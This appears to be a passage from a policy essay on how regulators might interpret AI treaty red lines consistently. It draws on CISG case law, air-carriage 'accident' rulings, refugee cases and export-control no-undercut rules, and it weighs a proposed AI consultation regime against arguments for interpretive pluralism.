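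Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Olympic Airways v. Husain* (2004), argued that courts should consider foreign rulings on a shared treaty. He reasoned that these rulings are evidence of what the parties originally understood, that the parties probably wanted their courts to aim for consistency, and that other countries' appeal courts deserve respectful consideration. The first reason is weak, because he relied on English and Australian judgments from 2003 about a 1929 treaty. The second is better, and it suits a red line, because states accept one on the assumption that others will be held to the same rule.

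### The duty in the UN sales convention

The UN Convention on Contracts for the International Sale of Goods (1980) governs many cross-border sales between businesses, unless the parties opt out. Almost 100 states have joined it, and no international court hears appeals on it. Article 7(1) requires anyone interpreting the convention to consider its international character, the goal of applying it the same way everywhere, and good faith in trade.

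The article does not mention foreign rulings. Conde considers the phrase "regard is to be had" ambiguous, but concludes that foreign rulings have strong persuasive authority. Several courts have gone further and read the article as requiring judges to consider them. CISG-online's *Cross-citations in CISG case law* lists such statements from Italy, Austria, Norway and Switzerland, among others. In 2004, a court in Padua held that foreign rulings do not bind judges, but that judges must consider them very carefully. It added that judges cannot secure uniformity merely by avoiding their own country's definitions. That seems right, because two judges can both ignore national law and still reach different answers.

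Judges can only consider rulings they can find and read, so the UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) has run a database called CLOUT since 1988. States designate experts as national correspondents, who look for relevant judgments and arbitral awards and write abstracts of them. The abstracts are free on UNCITRAL's *Case law* page. In July 2026, UNCITRAL agreed to distribute them through the legal research company Jus Mundi as well, according to Daily Jus' *The UNCITRAL Secretariat and Jus Mundi Announce Collaboration to Expand Global Access* (2026). UNCITRAL also publishes a digest that arranges the case law by article.

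In 2001, scholars founded the CISG Advisory Council, a private body made up mostly of professors. It has issued more than 20 opinions on disputed points of the treaty. No state gave it any authority, so courts follow its opinions only when they find the reasoning persuasive. The Council has therefore avoided the kind of dispute over competence that damaged the ILO's supervision.

### How often courts look abroad

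Researchers have counted the sales cases, but no reliable figure seems to exist for the share that cite a foreign ruling. In 2000, a court in Vigevano, Italy, cited about 40 foreign decisions in one judgment. Commentators still single out the judgment, which suggests few courts have done anything similar.

National courts hear many cases involving the convention. Alper's *Empirical Findings CISG 2025* counts 231 reported in 2025, with the most from the Netherlands and the second most from the United States, though some of these cases merely held that the convention did not apply. American courts were slow to use the convention. A study by Carolina Arlota and Brian McCall, described in Transnational Litigation Blog's *New Empirical Study on CISG Litigation* (2024), found 392 published American decisions that mentioned it between 1988 and 2020, about 12 a year. Schroeter (2014) blames the convention's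 limited role in practice partly on businesses, lawyers and courts that do not accept it.

Judges who apply the convention often read it through their own country's sales law, which scholars call the homeward trend. In the 1990s, one American appeals court did this and another did not. Under the parol evidence rule of American contract law, a court may not use earlier oral statements to contradict a complete written contract. In 1993, the Fifth Circuit said that this rule applied whether the convention or Texas law governed the sale. In MCC-Marble (1998), a Florida tile retailer had signed an Italian supplier's order form, with printed terms in a language the retailer's president did not speak. The Eleventh Circuit held that the convention contains no parol evidence rule, so the judge had to hear evidence that neither side had meant the printed terms to apply. The Advisory Council later took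 the same view.

In *Parol Evidence Under the CISG*, Cross reconsiders scholars' general praise for MCC-Marble and condemnation of the homeward trend. Some courts openly defend a mild form of that trend. UNCITRAL's digest reports rulings that judges may draw on domestic sales law when the convention uses similar words. The danger is that a judge will assume a familiar word needs no research. An American regulator who read "substantial" in an AI treaty would know dozens of American cases on the word that a Chinese regulator would not.

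Lazerow (2019) considers uniform application nearly impossible but still worth seeking. The convention has six official languages, courts and arbitrators write in many others, and many decisions never become public. An AI treaty negotiated at the UN would start with the same problems.

### "Accident" in the air carriage conventions

The Warsaw Convention of 1929 makes an airline liable when an "accident" injures a passenger on an international flight. The Montreal Convention of 1999, which replaced it for most purposes, kept the word, but neither treaty defines it.

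Valerie Saks went deaf in one ear after an Air France jet descended normally into Los Angeles in 1980. In *Air France v. Saks* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against her and defined an accident as "an unexpected or unusual event or happening that is external to the passenger". Because the treaty was drafted in French, the Court examined what the word meant to French lawyers. It also cited a Paris appeal court and European scholars, and said that the opinions of courts in other countries that had joined the treaty deserved "considerable weight".

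English and Australian courts adopted the Saks definition of an accident, but they still disagreed with the U.S. Supreme Court about whether inaction can be one. In Husain, an asthmatic passenger died after a flight attendant refused three times to move him away from cigarette smoke, and the Supreme Court held that a refusal to act can be an accident. Appeal courts in England and Australia had just ruled that inaction cannot be, in claims that airlines had failed to warn passengers about blood clots. In a footnote, the majority said that it was hesitant to follow intermediate courts and that the facts were different. Scalia pointed out in dissent that the English judges had considered this very death and agreed that it was an accident, because the refusal formed part of a larger incident. The majority could have adopted that reasoning and avoided the conflict.

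The Court of Justice of the European Union then produced its own definition of an accident in *Niki Luftfahrt* (2019). A cup of hot coffee had tipped over on a 2015 flight and scalded a girl, and nobody could establish why. The airline argued that an accident had to arise from a hazard typical of aviation. The court rejected that condition and described an accident as "an unforeseen, harmful and involuntary event". It wrote that it had to interpret the convention uniformly, yet it cited no court outside the EU. Taken literally, "involuntary" might even exclude a hijacking, which American courts count as an accident.

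Two cases about aircraft stairs, decided five weeks apart in 2022, show how the difference can affect passengers. Jennifer Moore fell at Heathrow because the last step was 13 inches high and the others were about 7.4. In *Moore v. British Airways PLC* (2022), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit asked whether an ordinary, reasonable passenger would have expected that step, and left the answer to a jury. The court drew this test partly from English and Australian judgments, and cited the EU court to support its view that a passenger's private expectations do not count. It acknowledged in a footnote that the EU definition "differs somewhat" but did not decide the consequences.

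A passenger fell in Vienna while carrying her son, and nobody could find a cause. In *Austrian Airlines (Exoneration de la responsabilite du transporteur aerien)* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the unexplained fall was an accident under the Montreal Convention. England's Court of Appeal had decided in Barclay (2008) that a fall alone cannot be an accident, because something external must have caused it. The EU court's advocate general had agreed with Barclay (Deka Chambers, *Tearing up the definition of ‘accident’ under the Montreal Convention*, 2022), but the court's judgment does not mention that case.

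An English judge soon had to choose between the EU ruling and the Saks approach in the case of Mr Arthern, who slipped on water and de-icing fluid that passengers had carried into a Ryanair cabin on their shoes. According to Deka Chambers' *The interpretation of the word ‘Accident’* (2023), Justice Farbey considered the EU ruling but gave it little persuasive value because "the reasoning is brief". She kept the Saks approach, and Arthern lost. CMS Law-Now's *A slippery issue* (2023) connects her "ordinary, reasonable passenger" with the American ruling in Moore. However, her passenger also has reasonable knowledge of common airline practice, as Kennedys' *Clarity provided on test for unusual and unexpected event under Montreal Convention* explains, so the English test is somewhat more favourable to airlines than the American one.

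| What happened | Court | Accident? |
|---|---|---|
| Deafness after normal changes in cabin pressure | U.S. Supreme Court, 1985 | No |
| Refusal to move an asthmatic passenger away from smoke | U.S. Supreme Court, 2004 | Yes |
| Slip on a plastic strip in the cabin floor | English Court of Appeal, 2008 | No |
| Coffee that tipped over for unknown reasons | Court of Justice of the European Union, 2019 | Yes |
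| Fall from an unusually high last step | First Circuit, 2022 | For a jury to decide |
| Unexplained fall on aircraft stairs | Court of Justice of the European Union, 2022 | Yes |
| Slip on water and de-icing fluid | English High Court, 2023 | No |

The gap may still be growing. *Accidents on board an aircraft* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2023) reports that in July 2023 the court extended liability to inadequate first aid after a jug of coffee had scalded a passenger. *The Court of Justice of the European Union and the Montreal Convention* (Deka Chambers, 2023) describes the ruling as contrary to some authorities elsewhere and notes that EU judgments are now only persuasive in England. *U.S. Legal Developments in Air Carrier Liability* (Banino, 2026) reports that a Texas court excused a crew's imperfect response when a 13-year-old boy collapsed. The two results are compatible,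 though, because the boy's collapse, unlike the jug's fall, was not itself an accident.

American, English and Australian courts therefore kept their interpretations close for decades by referring to one another's decisions. The court that broke with them was the only one discussed here that is a final interpreter for many countries. It had a possible justification, since the Montreal Convention's preamble emphasises consumers while the Warsaw Convention was meant to shelter a young industry. But it did not give this as its reason for departing from Saks, so the English judge had little to weigh. If the EU, the United States and China each had a final interpreter for an AI red line, the three interpreters could split in the same way on a larger scale.

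### Adan and Aitseguer

Governments care much more about who counts as a refugee than about how a court defines an accident with a coffee cup. The Refugee Convention of 1951 protects people with a well-founded fear of persecution for reasons such as race, religion or political opinion, but it does not specify who the persecutor must be. Any state that is party to it may take a dispute about its meaning to the International Court of Justice, but none has done so.

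In the 1990s, most states counted harm by armed groups as persecution if the state failed to protect the victims. Germany required the persecutor to be a state or a body resembling one. France required the state at least to encourage or tolerate the persecution. Lul Adan had fled clan violence in Somalia, which had no effective government, and reached Britain through Germany. Hamid Aitseguer had come through France and feared an Islamist armed group that the Algerian government was fighting. Both asylum claims would probably have failed under the narrower readings.

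The British government wanted to send two asylum seekers back to Germany and France. A 1996 statute allowed this only if those countries would not send them on to a third country "otherwise than in accordance with" the Refugee Convention. The government argued that the German and French readings of the Convention were reasonable even if British courts disagreed with them. In December 2000, the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, rejected this argument. Lord Steyn wrote that a national court must look for the treaty's international meaning, unconstrained by its own legal culture, and that there can be only one true meaning. The Lords found that the Convention covered persecution by non-state groups, so the two removals were unlawful.

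The Lords had examined French and German practice closely, as mutual reference requires, and this led them to openly refuse to cooperate. Their judgment did not bind France or Germany, and it did not control British policy for long, because Parliament had already passed a statute requiring officials to treat other EU states as complying with the Convention.

Legislation ended the dispute within the EU. A directive of April 2004 listed non-state groups among the possible persecutors where the state, or whoever controls the territory, is unable or unwilling to protect people. France had changed its law the previous December, while governments were still negotiating the directive, and Germany's new rule took effect in January 2005. The Court of Justice of the European Union could then interpret the common text. Switzerland is better evidence that countries can converge by consulting each other's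 practice. Its asylum appeals commission was not bound by EU law, but it gave up the narrower reading in 2006 after reviewing what other countries did.

### What AI regulators would lack

Courts hear many sales and aviation cases, so a court that gets a point wrong will soon have a chance to correct it, and a mistaken ruling stands out against the others. An AI red line might produce only a handful of rulings in its first years, because few companies train the most advanced models and a regulator with a lax reading may never issue a decision. Other bodies would then probably copy the earliest ruling, whether or not it was sound.

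Courts also publish their reasons, which is how the English judge could tell that the EU ruling was thinly reasoned. An AI regulator would have grounds to keep its reasons secret, because a full account of how a model helped volunteers through a laboratory task could help someone make a weapon, and developers would claim trade secrets.

The low stakes for governments may matter most. The scalded girl's claim was for €8,500, and no state's security depended on it. In the refugee cases, where governments wanted to control migration, France and Germany kept their readings until legislators intervened. The House of Lords could rule against its own government because its judges were independent. A regulator who answers to a minister often lacks that independence, so mutual reference is more promising among courts and independent regulators than among ministries that are also promoting a national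 AI industry.

### A duty of mutual reference for AI

A treaty could go further than the sales convention's vague "regard" and require every regulator to publish its reasons when it applies a red line to a model, including when it investigates and decides to do nothing. Otherwise, the public record would contain mostly strict readings and few lax ones. In the invented biological-weapons dispute, the national regulator would publish the three success rates and explain why it relied on the 12 per cent achieved with safeguards, but leave out the laboratory instructions.

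The regulators would file these decisions in a shared register, indexed by disputed term. CLOUT is a good starting point, but it depends on contributors to find cases and on abstracts that can omit the decisive reasoning. An AI register would need compulsory filing, full translations and a confidential section where other regulators could check the dangerous details. It could also copy CISG-online's *Most frequently cited CISG decisions (international citations only)*, which ranks rulings by how often courts in other countries have cited them, so that regulators could see which interpretations had persuaded others abroad.

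Before adopting a different reading, a regulator would have to name the earlier decision and explain the departure. It should say whether it disputes the facts, the meaning of the word or the way the other body applied it. A regulator that took safeguards into account would have to answer the safety institute's argument that users can bypass them. Saying that its own law is different would not be enough where both bodies apply the same treaty. Courts could check whether the regulator had given an explanation, even if they deferred to the regulator on its content.

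This duty would mainly reduce accidental divergence, which occurs when a regulator does not know of an earlier ruling or assumes that a familiar word has its domestic meaning. A government determined to protect its developers could comply by carefully explaining a lax reading, and developers elsewhere would cite it. The register would at least give other governments a dated record, in the regulator's own words, of the change in reading.

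## Duties to consult and no-undercut rules in export control

A shared register would let regulators read each other's decisions on an AI red line, but one regulator could still clear a model that another had refused. Export-control officials try to prevent this kind of conflict by requiring consultation. When a government refuses to license a sale of sensitive equipment, it sends its partners a confidential denial notice recording what it refused and why. Under a no-undercut rule, a partner that receives the same request promises to consult the refusing government before approving it.

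A duty to consult suits states that would never accept a common judge. Neither government concedes authority to the other, and they discuss a single sale instead of the general meaning of a rule. They also have a commercial reason to take part, because refusing a sale costs a government's own exporter money and adds little security if a foreign competitor then supplies the same machine.

A no-undercut rule also catches lax decisions, which seldom reach a court. If one government has already refused an export, another that plans to approve it must first consult.

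### The rules of the four supplier groups

Supplier states coordinate their export controls through four informal groups. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) covers nuclear items and related dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The Australia Group covers chemical and biological items, and the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) covers missiles, drones and their components. The Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms and other dual-use technology. All four decide by consensus, none creates legally binding obligations, and each leaves licensing to national governments. Their public guidance sets these terms:

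| Group | Refusals that members report | Deadline for reporting | How long a refusal counts | Consultation before approval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSG | Dual-use items | None stated | While the notice is active | Yes |
| Australia Group | Listed chemical and biological items | None stated | Until it expires or the refusing state rescinds it | Yes, for an essentially identical export |
| MTCR | Listed missile items | None stated | None stated | Yes |
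| Wassenaar | Dual-use items refused to non-members | 60 days for sensitive items, preferably 30; twice a year for the rest | Three years, for sensitive items | No |

At a 1992 meeting in Warsaw, members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed not to approve a dual-use transfer without first consulting the state that had issued a denial notice for it. This is the group's own account, which the International Atomic Energy Agency circulated in *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026). The main text of the group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology* (2023) is weaker. It makes an earlier refusal one factor for licensing officials to consider, and calls for governments to consult "as necessary and appropriate".

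Under the Australia Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015), two exports are essentially identical if they involve the same agent or chemical, or equipment with the same or similar specifications, and go to the same consignee. The no-undercut policy excludes refusals under "catch-all" controls, which cover unlisted goods that may be meant for a weapons programme. According to the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Missile Technology FAQs*, many countries take such refusals into account anyway when applying the equivalent missile rule.

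MTCR partners must consult before they consider an export that another partner has reported refusing. The MTCR also has one red line, an absolute ban on exporting production facilities for its most sensitive category, which includes rockets and drones able to carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. No MTCR body decides what counts as such a facility. Each partner applies the guidelines at its own discretion, and partners discuss any questions bilaterally.

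The Wassenaar Arrangement requires members to notify each other of some approvals but has no general no-undercut rule. Its *Basic Documents* (2015) provide that one member's refusal does not oblige the others to refuse. For items on two lists of sensitive goods, a member that approves a transaction essentially identical to one another member refused in the previous three years must tell the others within 60 days. Because this notice comes after the approval, consultation may be too late to stop the sale.

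### From a refusal to a second request

Suppose an institute outside the groups wants to buy a large fermenter, a vessel that can grow microbes for vaccines or weapons. States A and B belong to the Australia Group.

1. A manufacturer in A applies for an export licence. A suspects that the institute works for a weapons programme and refuses.
2. A sends the other members a denial notice.
3. The institute orders a similar fermenter from a manufacturer in B, which applies to B's licensing office.
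4. B's officials search the notices, compare the specifications and the consignee, and find a match. They cannot yet grant the licence.
5. B consults A, which can explain its reasons and share intelligence if it wishes.
6. B refuses, approves with conditions or approves outright. Under the guidelines, the transfer remains its "sole and sovereign judgment".

The institute could avoid the rule by ordering through a trading company. The consignee would then be different, so B would not have to consult A unless B's officials discovered the connection.

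Under Wassenaar, B could undercut A by accident. If A refused to license a sensitive laser on 1 March, its notice could arrive as late as 30 April. B might approve the same sale on 1 April without knowing about the refusal. It would then have until 31 May to report its approval, and the buyer could be using the laser by then.

### What the groups have achieved

*Nonproliferation* (2002), by the audit office of the US Congress (GAO), is the most detailed public audit, but it is now 24 years old. It found that the United States had reported none of its 27 relevant refusals to the Australia Group between 1996 and 2001, so other members could have approved the same exports without knowing they were undercutting a US refusal. About half the members of Wassenaar, then the only group with deadlines for these notices, sent them late. Some governments also took up to a year to write agreed changes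 to the control lists into national law.

GAO also reported that US officials credited the MTCR with helping to end ballistic missile programmes in Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, South Africa and Taiwan. But governments had put other kinds of pressure on these programmes, so GAO could not attribute the results to the export-control groups alone. The effect of consultation is even harder to isolate because members keep their notices secret, so outsiders cannot count how often it changed a decision.

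According to the IAEA document, almost all refusals by NSG members have concerned countries whose nuclear programmes were not fully open to inspection. Members therefore largely agreed on which buyers were dangerous. Regulators applying an AI red line would probably lack this advantage, because they would often disagree about a model built by a company in one of their own countries.

### China's reactors in Pakistan

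A duty to consult does little when a government has settled on a reading that its partners reject. Under the NSG's rules for reactors and other specifically nuclear items, a state that the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not recognise as a nuclear power must accept IAEA safeguards (inspections and accounting) on all its peaceful nuclear activities before members may supply it. Pakistan, which has never joined the treaty, does not meet this condition.

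When China joined the NSG in 2004, it had already built one reactor at Chashma in Pakistan and agreed to build another. For late joiners, paragraph 4(c) of the guidelines in the IAEA's *Communication received from the Permanent Mission of the Republic of Korea* (2016) limits the safeguards condition to "agreements (to be) drawn up after their date of adherence". In 2010 China confirmed plans for two more reactors and maintained that an older cooperation agreement with Pakistan covered them. The US government replied that the new reactors went beyond the projects China had disclosed when it joined, and that China therefore needed an exemption from the group.

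The two governments disagreed about what counts as an "agreement". If the word includes a general framework for cooperation, China could keep adding reactors under the old one, but if it means a contract for a particular reactor, the exemption ended with the second reactor. The text gives China's reading some support, because the exemption mentions only agreements, while the preceding sentence of paragraph 4(c) mentions "agreements or contracts". But an exemption that keeps growing is hard to reconcile with the request in paragraph 4(d) that suppliers bring exempt deals under full safeguards as early as possible.

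The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) could not settle the question, because China could block any consensus against its own reading. The no-undercut rule did not apply, since it covers dual-use goods and not reactors. For sensitive reactor sales, members consult "as each deems appropriate". China finished the two disputed reactors by 2017 and two larger ones at Karachi by 2022. Work on a fifth reactor at Chashma began at the end of 2024. The group's *NSG Part 1 Guidelines* (2023) still contained the exemption for earlier deals.

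India had also stayed outside the treaty, but its supporters sought an exception from the NSG. In 2008 the group's members agreed by consensus to allow nuclear trade with India, citing its promises to separate civilian from military facilities and to continue its moratorium on nuclear tests. The United States had to win over every member for that exception, while China needed nobody's consent to rely on an interpretation. If an AI treaty required unanimity for exceptions but let each state interpret the ban for itself, a government with a plausible lax reading would likewise have no reason to ask for an exception.

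### Parallel controls outside Wassenaar

The consensus rule has also made it difficult for Wassenaar to keep its lists up to date. Russia, a member, has blocked many proposed additions since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Britain, Canada, France, Japan and Spain, among others, responded with similar national controls on quantum computers and advanced chip technology. The United States added its own in September 2024 and waived its new licence requirement for many exports to countries with equivalent controls.

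The EU has followed a similar course. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reports that the European Commission updated the EU's control list in September. The update reflects decisions that three of the groups took in 2025 and additional commitments that EU states had accepted within Wassenaar. The new entries include some advanced computing chips and chipmaking equipment.

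Like-minded states can therefore tighten controls without waiting for the most reluctant member, but they may no longer be told of each other's refusals. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Guidelines & Procedures, including the Initial Elements* (2011), members report refusals for items on the agreed lists, but this duty does not cover refusals under purely national controls. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), however, EU members should inform each other and the Commission when they refuse an export on the basis of a national list.

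### AI chips and models in 2026

The United States imposed the most extensive new controls on AI chips unilaterally. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, published on 19 November 2026, restricts chip exports to overseas data centres that rent out large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and other countries under a US arms embargo. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where the Commerce Department sees a high risk of diversion, with an exemption for American companies that meet reporting requirements.

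According to the rule, countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the American export-control system. Washington is thus using its control of scarce chips to influence other governments. It has less control over the machines that make the chips, because Dutch and Japanese companies build many of them. *Creating Effective Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (Chen and Tozzi, 2026) argues that the United States must rally its partners to keep such equipment from China.

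Models themselves face fewer export controls. The November rule formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. The government never enforced the Diffusion Rule. None of the four groups appears to have a denial-notice procedure designed for AI models, so two regulators that disagreed about a model would have no established way to discuss it.

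### Secrecy, outsiders and the lack of sanctions

Wassenaar members treat the information they exchange as privileged diplomatic communications. A practical reason for such secrecy, given in the EU regulation, is that published licensing data could help foreign suppliers undercut a refusal. The NSG also considers confidentiality necessary for frank discussion, but acknowledges that non-members have complained about a lack of transparency.

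Secrecy would cause more trouble in AI regulation than in export control. A developer could lose access to several markets because of evidence it had never seen, and the public could not tell whether a regulator had ignored a warning. Regulators could reduce both problems by showing the developer the evidence against its model and publishing the outcome of each consultation without the dangerous technical details.

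Non-members are a more serious difficulty. The groups began as clubs, and a British Foreign Office file, *Pages 43-44 from FCO 177-695* (2023), records that the NSG's dual-use arrangement would let members keep out governments they did not want. China belongs to the NSG but not to the other three groups. It has its own export controls, and in October 2026 it announced that it would add 40 AI, biotechnology and solar products to a list of goods that exporters must register, according to Law360's *China Tightens Export Controls On AI, Biotech Technologies*. But a government cannot learn from its own controls what others have refused. States outside the NSG can promise to follow its guidelines, but they gain no rights by doing so and presumably cannot demand to see denial notices.

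Governments can share notices with a state that is not a full member of their group. Britain has left the EU but still applies the EU's dual-use rules to exports from Northern Ireland. A European Commission report on EU Monitor describes a secure system that lets British officials see EU refusals of essentially identical transactions and consult the state concerned. China and the United States could exchange notices about AI models through a similar channel without joining the same alliance or agreeing on a wider treaty.

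A government can also consult and still approve the export. When Russia sold nuclear fuel to India in 2001, it relied on an NSG exception for supplies essential to the safe operation of existing facilities. The US government said that the sale broke Russia's commitments, but GAO found that the group had no direct means of stopping the sale. The MTCR likewise has no compliance or verification provisions.

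Supporters of consultation can reply that few rival states would have joined a system with automatic penalties. A powerful member can still impose its own penalties, as the United States threatens to do over chips, but its partners may then adopt its interpretation out of fear rather than because of the evidence.

### A no-undercut rule for AI models

Drafters of an AI rule would need a different test for whether two cases match. Export officials check whether the recipient is the same because the danger usually depends on who receives the item, whereas a red line may forbid a model whoever uses it. Regulators should therefore treat two models as the same if one derives from the other's weights, so that a developer cannot escape the rule by renaming a model or lightly retraining it. They should also not copy the NSG's exemption for software "in the public domain", because it would exempt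 models whose weights anyone can download and pass on.

The rule itself could be short. A regulator that bars a model under a red line tells all the others within five working days, and none of them clears that model until it has exchanged evidence with the refusing regulator, for which they have 30 days. Five further provisions would make it workable:

- The refusing regulator sends its test results and its reading of the disputed term within ten working days. If it sends nothing, the pause ends.
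- The other regulator replies with its own evidence. If they disagree about the facts, they repeat the test together.
- After 30 days, the second regulator may still clear the model, but it first sends written reasons to all the others and publishes a summary.
- If the developer wants to publish the weights, the pause continues until an independent laboratory has repeated the test, up to a limit of 90 days.
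- A refusal counts for one year, unless the regulator renews it on fresh evidence.

The deadlines stop a government from delaying a rival's model indefinitely by refusing it and then staying silent. Similarly, EU export law normally gives an authority ten working days to say whether it considers another state's transaction essentially identical to one it refused. If it doesn't reply, the transaction is treated as not essentially identical. The one-year limit is shorter than Wassenaar's three years because developers change their models and safeguards much faster than manufacturers redesign equipment such as fermenters.

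In the invented dispute over biological weapons, suppose a foreign regulator adopted the safety institute's reading and barred the model because 30 per cent of novices succeeded without its safeguards. The national regulator, which relied on the 12 per cent who succeeded with safeguards on, would have to wait 30 days before clearing the model. Since both accept the figures, they could use that time to discuss whether the safeguards would hold. Evidence that users had already bypassed them might change the national regulator's decision, even if the two still disagreed about what "substantial" means. If the decision stood, the national regulator could clear access through the developer's own servers, but would have to explain why it trusted the safeguards.

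The rule would still depend on a regulator refusing first. A developer that can choose where to apply could start with the most lenient regulator, whose approval would trigger no consultation. A later refusal elsewhere should therefore oblige that regulator to reopen its decision and consult within the same 30 days. Reopening the decision would come too late if the model's weights had already been published, so every regulator would need notice of a planned release before the first approval.

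## The case for allowing several readings

Supporters of final courts, lead regulators and no-undercut rules all want fewer divergent readings of a red line. Other scholars think states should often let such readings stand. They defend interpretive pluralism, which the American legal scholar Stith (2007) defines in *Securing the Rule of Law through Interpretive Pluralism* as the absence of a single binding interpretation. He adds that this does not make every reading equally good. A pluralist can think the national regulator in the invented dispute over biological weapons misread "substantial" and still oppose giving any one body the power to overrule it.

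### Koskenniemi and Leino on the judges' anxiety

Between 1999 and 2001, two successive presidents of the International Court of Justice, Stephen Schwebel and Gilbert Guillaume, warned the UN General Assembly about the growing number of international tribunals. They feared that tribunals would interpret the same rule in conflicting ways and suggested that other tribunals ask the Court for advisory opinions on general international law.

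Koskenniemi and Päivi Leino replied in 2002 that the judges were partly worried about losing their own authority. Most academic commentators saw little danger, and the alarm came almost entirely from the court that would have headed the proposed hierarchy. Guillaume had complained that specialised courts favour their own disciplines. Koskenniemi and Leino agreed, but thought his court did the same by favouring sovereign states and diplomatic compromise.

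Koskenniemi and Leino argue that institutions interpret general law differently because they have different goals. A human rights committee wants to protect individuals, while a trade panel wants to promote trade. Anyone who makes one reading final therefore decides whose goals prevail. They see little virtue in consistency for its own sake, since applying an unjust or unworkable law consistently does not improve it.

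Their argument covers different readings of one rule, because they trace the conflict to new bodies applying the same general law. It would apply to any institution that offered to be the final interpreter of an AI red line. A ministry that promotes the AI industry would bring different priorities to the job than a safety institute that looks for hazards.

But judges can want power and still be right that conflicting readings leave people unsure of the law. Koskenniemi and Leino's 2002 evidence is also partly out of date. They observed that no other institution wanted the Court to check its work, and cited the ILO, which since 1946 had never used its power to refer a dispute over interpretation to the Court. The ILO has since referred one, over the right to strike.

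### Compatibility instead of unity

In 1971, the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann predicted that global law would split by social sector, such as the economy or science, rather than by territory. *Regime-Collisions* (2004), by Andreas Fischer-Lescano and Gunther Teubner, treats his prediction as fulfilled. The French version, *Collisions de régimes*, argues that legal conflicts reflect deeper divisions in global society. Fischer-Lescano and Teubner see no higher level at which anyone could resolve these conflicts, so they consider the search for legal unity hopeless.

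The separate bodies of law can still be compatible. According to Forschung Frankfurt's *Recht in den Spannungsfeldern der Weltgesellschaft* (2007), the two scholars want the law to translate a clash between sectors into the terms of the case at hand, offer a peaceful forum for it, and protect each sector from domination by the others.

The theory fits part of the invented dispute. The court reads the ban narrowly because criminal law protects defendants, while the safety institute reads it broadly because its engineers expect safeguards to fail. The theory is less helpful when two national AI regulators with the same training and task interpret the same clause differently. They work in the same sector but in different territories, so the theory mainly supports different rules for different fields.

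Other pluralists are more hopeful. William Burke-White's *International Legal Pluralism* (2004) argues that international law is becoming a pluralist system rather than fragmenting, and that this can strengthen its rules and institutions. In *Global Legal Pluralism* (2007), Berman also sees value in having several forums that respond to one another. He borrows the legal scholar Robert Cover's word "jurispathic" for rulings that kill off rival interpretations.

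Berman accepts that such rulings are sometimes necessary. In *Global Legal Pluralism as a Normative Project*, Berman (2018) wants procedures that get officials into the habit of considering and attempting deference to other communities, without requiring them to defer every time.

Four separate arguments support these positions, and they do not all justify different readings of the same rule.

### Local legitimacy

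People may accept a law more readily when it comes from a community they belong to. Berman worries that universal rules ignore these attachments and silence less powerful groups. Megret (2020) defends variation in international criminal justice on similar grounds. The defence uses the "margin of appreciation", the leeway that the European Court of Human Rights leaves to national authorities. Megret thinks this doctrine can justify local differences in principle and help decide how far national systems may depart from central norms.

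AI governance has a representation problem. The book review *Architecture Without an Architect* (Chesterman, 2026) cites a 2024 UN estimate that only seven states were party to all seven of the most important international AI initiatives, while about a hundred were party to none. If those seven states had the final say on what a red line means, most of the world would have no part in the decision.

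Berman uses two examples to show the limits of the local argument. A higher authority may override a local decision to reject a cap on greenhouse gas emissions, because the local calculation leaves out the harm to everyone else. It has less reason to override a permissive local rule on nicotine, since the community can choose to accept the harm to its own health.

By this test, local legitimacy can support different readings of one rule if each reading affects only the country that adopts it. Two countries could reasonably disagree about when a social score uses data from an "unrelated" context. But a lax reading of the ban on help with biological weapons is much closer to the emissions case, so concern for legitimacy counts against letting one country decide how to read that ban.

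### Experiment under uncertainty

Nobody yet knows the best test for many AI prohibitions. If regulators try different ones, they can compare the results and adopt whichever works best. Berman cites the American idea of states as "laboratories" of innovation. He adds that harmonisation usually lags behind technology because it mostly codifies existing agreement.

The laboratory image usually refers to states that pass different laws. Jonathan Charney, an international lawyer quoted by Koskenniemi and Leino, applied it to tribunals that approach the same subject differently. He saw this as a "level of experimentation" in the search for the best rule. His version of the argument also supports different readings of one text.

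The main objection is that an experiment only works if people can observe and survive its failures. Suppose one country interprets a ban on emotion recognition at work as covering software that analyses call-centre workers' voices, and another does not. Researchers can compare workers' complaints in the two countries, and the second country can change its interpretation.

States adopt absolute prohibitions partly because some failures cannot be detected in time or survived. A lax reading of the biological-weapons ban might appear to work for years only because nobody had tried to build a weapon. If someone then succeeded, regulators would learn of their mistake too late. They also could not properly compare the lax reading with a strict one, because a pathogen or published model weights could spread to countries that used the strict reading.

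Pluralists can answer that a single mistaken interpreter is the greater danger. On this view, adopting a single reading is also an experiment, one that includes everyone and has no comparison group. If the only interpreter relies on the 12 per cent success rate with safeguards, and the safeguards then fail, no regulator will have kept the model out.

That answer is strong where a strict regulator can protect its own population, for example by keeping a harmful system out of its workplaces. It is weaker where harm crosses borders, because a final interpreter that read the red line strictly would protect people whom divided regulators could not.

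Regulators could keep much of the benefit of allowing several readings by experimenting with tests instead of releases. If several institutes tested an unreleased model under different readings and the safeguards failed, the public would not be harmed. These tests would not justify releasing the model under the laxest reading.

### Discovery of error

A second interpreter may notice what the first one missed. Berman (2022), in *Ruth Bader Ginsburg and a Jurisprudence of Legal Pluralism*, summarises Cover's 1981 defence of overlapping courts. Cover argued that they offer a greater chance of correcting errors and more room for new ideas. Judges who know that others may decide the same matter may also take a more restrained view of their own power.

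Berman illustrates the process with Argentina. In 2003, the Spanish judge Baltasar Garzón sought the extradition of dozens of Argentines over human rights abuses committed under the military government of the 1970s. Amnesty laws had shielded them from prosecution at home. About a month later, both houses of Argentina's Congress voted to annul those laws.

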